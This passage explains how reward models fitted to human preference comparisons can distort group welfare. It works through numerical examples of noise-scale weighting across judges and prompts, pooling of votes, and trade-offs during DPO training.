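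Comparisons involving other options can even make the fitted reward reverse a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reproduces an example by Ge and colleagues in which 60% of voters have one ranking of six options and 40% have nearly the opposite one, but all of them prefer c′ to c. The reward must be a weighted sum of two features, and c′ and c are almost identical on both. The weights that best fit all the comparisons put c slightly ahead of c′, because the disagreements about the other options are much more numerous and determine the weights.

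Comparisons between responses to different prompts may provide more information about preference strength. Sun and colleagues recommend them because such responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more accurate. Suppose judges rank four responses from best to worst: a safe dose, a clean letter, the same letter with a typo, and a lethal dose. If all four have utilities on a common scale, the utility gap between the two doses must be larger than the gap between the two letters, whatever the noise.

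The order doesn't determine how much larger the difference is. If the only records are one unanimous vote for each neighbouring pair, the linear theory of Soudry and colleagues implies that the dose gap eventually grows three times as fast as the letter gap, because it spans three links. It is also unclear whether judges would compare the stakes or just how well each response answers its own prompt. Widely separated responses give more reliable rankings, but Sun and colleagues' error bound for rewards is better when the two responses are close.

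### Adding gaps across people and prompts

Fitting each person's rewards separately and adding them up gives more weight to people whose choices are more consistent. For example, one careful judge might value A ten cents more than B with a noise scale of one cent, while nine uncertain judges each value B $5 more than A with a noise scale of $5. The careful judge contributes 10 in favour of A, and the others contribute 1 each in favour of B. The sum favours A by 1, although the group would be $44.90 better off with B. If the careful judge always chose A, their fitted gap would be infinite and would decide the result no matter how many others disagreed.

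Pooling the votes before fitting prevents this. In the same group, about 34% of the pooled votes would go to A, and the fitted gap would be 0.65 in favour of B. However consistent one person is, they affect the result only through their own votes. But pooling also gives someone who barely cares as much influence as someone who cares a great deal, as in the 60–40 splits. Rawat describes pooled rewards as the result of an aggregation rule that depends on whom the developers ask, which model they assume and which loss they use. He concludes that such rewards don't support judgements about welfare without a further structural interpretation.

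The same distortion arises across prompts. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model is better by 100 on a medical prompt, and another is better by 0.2 on each of two less important prompts, so the first is ahead by 99.6 in total value. Suppose the noise scale is 25 for the difficult medical question and 0.02 for the easy ones. The fitted gaps are then 4 for the medical prompt and 10 for each of the others, so the second model is ahead by 20 to 4. If all three preferences were unanimous, both totals would be infinite, and the outcome would depend on whatever kept the gaps finite in practice, such as the length of training or the number of judges per prompt.

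Adding rewards across prompts would matter less if the policy could improve each response independently. The best policy for the KL-penalized objective would then depend only on the gaps within each prompt, so an inflated gap on a spelling prompt would not harm the medical answer. Real models share parameters between prompts and train for a limited time, which forces trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell. Some of these changes may be random variation, but they are consistent with training that improves some prompts at the expense of others.

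Asking labelers how much they would pay for an improvement doesn't remove the need to choose a common unit either. A rich labeler may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement, which is a reason to divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do. But this also removes real differences in how much people care. A labeler who would pay $100 to correct dangerous advice and $1 to remove a typo gets the same normalized values as one who would pay $1 and one cent.
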